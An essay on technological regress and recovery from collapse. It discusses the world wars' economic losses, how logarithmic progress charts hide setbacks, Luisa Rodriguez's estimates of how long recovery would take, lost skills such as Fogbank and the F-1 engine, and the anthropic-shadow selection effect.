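The wars destroyed far more. Output per person in Germany and Japan fell by more than half from its wartime peak, and neither country passed that peak until about 1956. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person grew 1.3% a year from 1870 to 1913, 0.9% from 1913 to 1950, and 2.9% from 1950 to 1973. On those figures, the world in 1950 was about 13% poorer than if growth had continued at its pre-1913 rate, and it made up the difference in about nine years.

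In the model of growth and loss, the wars were large but temporary losses, followed by faster growth than before. Germany and Japan had lost a terrible number of people, as well as buildings and machines, but enough engineers and skilled workers survived to rebuild. Both countries could also buy equipment and ideas from the United States, which the war had left largely undamaged. They could not have done so if every industrial country had been bombed as heavily.

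The Second World War sped up progress in computing. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected data on calculating machines back to the nineteenth century and found that performance began improving much faster around the time of the war. Armies needed to break codes and calculate the paths of shells, and governments paid for machines that no business would have bought. Britain had ten Colossus code-breaking computers by the end of the war, and the US Army's ENIAC was finished a few months later.

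Allied bombs also destroyed Konrad Zuse's Z3, a programmable computer that had been running in Berlin since 1941. After the war, Britain dismantled most of its Colossus computers and kept them secret until the 1970s, so later designers could learn little from them.

### What a logarithmic chart can hide

Kurzweil has often said that his chart of computing power rises smoothly through the Depression and both world wars. The smoothness comes partly from how people draw such charts.

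A logarithmic scale makes both lasting interruptions and brief falls look small. Suppose computing per dollar doubles every two years, stops improving for six years and then resumes. It will always be an eighth of what it would have been, but on a chart that covers 15 powers of ten, this gap is only 6% of the height. On a chart with one centimetre for each power of ten, the American slump of 1929 to 1933 would be a dip of about 1.5 millimetres.

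A chart with widely spaced data points can hide an interruption in progress. If it has one machine from 1938 and the next from 1946, a straight line between them looks the same whether progress was steady or stopped for seven years and then jumped.

The choice of points matters even more, because charts of progress usually show the best machine yet built at each date, and such a record cannot fall. The Z3 stays in the history of computing even though bombing destroyed it. The same method would hide what was lost after Rome fell. The dome of the Pantheon, completed around AD 126, is 142 feet across, and the dome of Florence's cathedral, completed in 1436, averages about 143.5 feet. A chart of the world's widest domes would show a flat line between the two, then a slight rise. It would not show that builders in between had lost the technique, or that Filippo Brunelleschi had to study Roman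 ruins to work out how to cover the cathedral.

A chart can show technological regress only if it records what people could build in each year, including years when they could build less than earlier generations. This matters little for computing since 1945, because manufacturers released better machines almost every year. For the century before that, and for most other technologies, a smooth line is weak evidence that no regress occurred.

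### How long recovery might take

Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how long survivors of a global collapse would take to rebuild an industrial society if they had reverted to hunting and gathering. She wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

She expected farming to return quickly, because people in several parts of the world had invented it independently once the climate became stable. Industry had first appeared about 10,000 years after farming. She treated its return as a random event that might happen in any year, and got a range of 500 to 30,000 years. She meant this to represent an even chance of industrializing within 10,000 years, but the range fits a 63% chance; an even chance would give about 740 to 43,000 years. In a more pessimistic version, which assumed the first industrial revolution was a lucky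 accident, the average wait was 90,000 years.

Survivors would not be starting from nothing, so she then estimated how much faster or slower each difference would make them.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
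| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these gives a recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast. Dividing 10,000 years by those numbers gives her best-case estimate of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years gives her pessimistic estimate of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed comes from the fourth row, which Rodriguez called very speculative. Without it, the best case becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Property law and the scientific method seem unlikely to survive a fall to hunting and gathering if farming had not. A reader of the draft thought most survivors would regain twentieth-century technology within ten years of a collapse, because generators and books would be everywhere, but that reader was probably imagining a much milder disaster.

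Archaeological evidence suggests a figure in the same broad range. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) combined radiocarbon evidence from 16 regional studies and found that early populations often took centuries to recover from a decline, and in one case 2,000 years. Farming took about 2,000 years to become established in the Near East. Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer (2024) found that societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow from simple farming communities into complex states. Adding 500 years for industrialization to the periods for farming and state formation gives about 5,000 years. This estimate covers only societies that made these transitions and leaves out any that never would have.

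Riris and colleagues also found that populations that had declined more often recovered faster. The present world could therefore recover slowly from a general collapse, because it has had little practice at doing so.

### Fuel, skills and a single industrial revolution

Britain's industrial revolution ran on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and much of the world's most accessible coal and oil is gone. Rodriguez did not think this would prevent a recovery. One surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also burn charcoal or build water wheels. But the mine is useful only to people who can reach it and transport the coal, and charcoal requires a lot of forest. Rodriguez was less confident that enough would remain after several collapses.

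Other materials would be harder to get than they were the first time. Chemists need sulphur to make sulphuric acid, which is used to make fertilizer and batteries. People have already taken most of the sulphur from the easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, if they knew enough chemistry. But abandoned cities would be full of refined steel and copper.

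Whether enough knowledge would survive is a more serious doubt. Rodriguez counted 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. They would explain germs and crop rotation well enough, but surgeons and toolmakers also depend on knowledge that is hard to write down. According to Aeon's essay, people in industrial societies often do not understand even how a zip works, and organizations that would no longer exist hold much of a modern society's knowledge.

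The greatest uncertainty is how likely a society is to industrialize on its own, because this has happened only once. Some historians think that Rome or Song China came close and were unlucky. Others think that Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded them. If the second group is right, a society could remain at the level of Song China for a very long time. China's recent history is a poor guide to independent industrialization, because China could copy countries that had already industrialized as its share of workers in farming fell from about 80% to 25% in fifty years.

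Recovery also requires survivors. In a companion study, Rodriguez considered a disaster that left 8 million people in 800 scattered groups. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. This calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', so a common cause, such as a change in the climate, could make the true chance far higher. Rodriguez later came to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she had in the draft, and she gave extreme and lasting climate change as the main reason.

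### Skills that nobody teaches

Jonathan Blow, who designs and programs video games, argued in a 2019 talk, *Preventing the Collapse of Civilization*, that skills can disappear without any disaster. He said that technology gets worse unless each generation makes an effort to teach the next, and that some knowledge is lost each time it is passed on. Blow thought this was already happening in software, where faster hardware hides the decline. Programmers increasingly work with ready-made layers of code, so fewer of them understand what happens underneath, and users have come to accept that programs fail every day.

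American engineers stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, around the end of the 1980s. When the government wanted more, most of the people who had made it had left and the records were incomplete. Engineers rebuilt the process, but it did not work properly until they discovered that the original recipe had depended on an impurity, which their cleaner modern ingredients lacked. The people who first made Fogbank had not known the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

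NASA kept the documents for the F-1 engine, which powered the Moon rockets, but engineers who returned to the design in 2013 had to redo almost all of it. Workers had built each engine by hand and made adjustments they never recorded, and many of the standard parts were no longer sold. *Technically Lost* concludes that such unwritten skills can fade in little more than a decade after production stops. Such losses may also partly explain why nuclear reactors became so expensive in countries that had stopped building them.

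The Royal Navy's experience with scurvy shows how a loss can go unnoticed. By 1799 the navy was issuing lemon juice, which prevented the disease. In 1860 it switched to a substitute that hardly worked. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so few sailors were at sea long enough to fall ill, and doctors concluded that the juice had never been the cure. Polar explorers then began to die of scurvy again. Researchers did not work out the real cause until the twentieth century.

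These examples also count against Blow's larger conclusion. In every case people recovered the technique, or a better one, within decades of needing it, because the rest of industrial society was still functioning. His evidence about software is weaker still. Today's programmers know less about processors than their predecessors did, just as farmers who use tractors know less about horses. Losing a skill is dangerous only if people still depend on it and too few of them have it. AI could make this more common, since people who leave programming to AI agents may never learn it, and the agents need working data centres.

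### The selection effect

All of this evidence comes from failures that left someone alive to study them. People looking back will always find that no failure has killed everyone, however high the risk of extinction was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot an "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Suppose 1,000 planets have civilizations like ours, and over some period half of them suffer a catastrophe that kills everyone in nine cases out of ten. Then 500 planets have had no catastrophe, 50 have survived one, and 450 are empty. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have historians, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. A historian who estimated the risk from those planets' records would get 9%, when the true figure was 50%.

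In general, if the catastrophe has probability P and kills everyone with probability Q, the share of surviving planets that have a catastrophe in their past is

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

When Q is zero, the share equals P, so the historical record is accurate. As Q approaches 1, the share falls to zero for any P. The record is therefore least informative about the most destructive events.

Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low. The chance of surviving 250 years is 78% if the risk is 0.1% a year and 8% if it is 1%, so an outside observer would take survival as evidence of nearly ten to one for the lower risk. Some philosophers think survivors can reason in the same way, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad may reasonably suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. Others reply that survivors could not have observed anything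 else, so their survival is not evidence about the risk.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using evidence that does not depend on anyone's survival. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that if cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, observers should expect to find themselves on a planet that formed early. Because Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such disasters strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. This method works for dangers that existed long before people did, but not for recently invented technologies.

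The effect is also weaker for failures that would halt progress but leave people alive. Survivors of a permanent collapse could dig up old machines and realize their ancestors had known more. Nobody today is in that position. The records of Rome, the Depression and the wars are reasonable evidence about failures of similar size. They provide little evidence about a failure that reached every region at once, because the recoveries all depended on some part of the world that had escaped.
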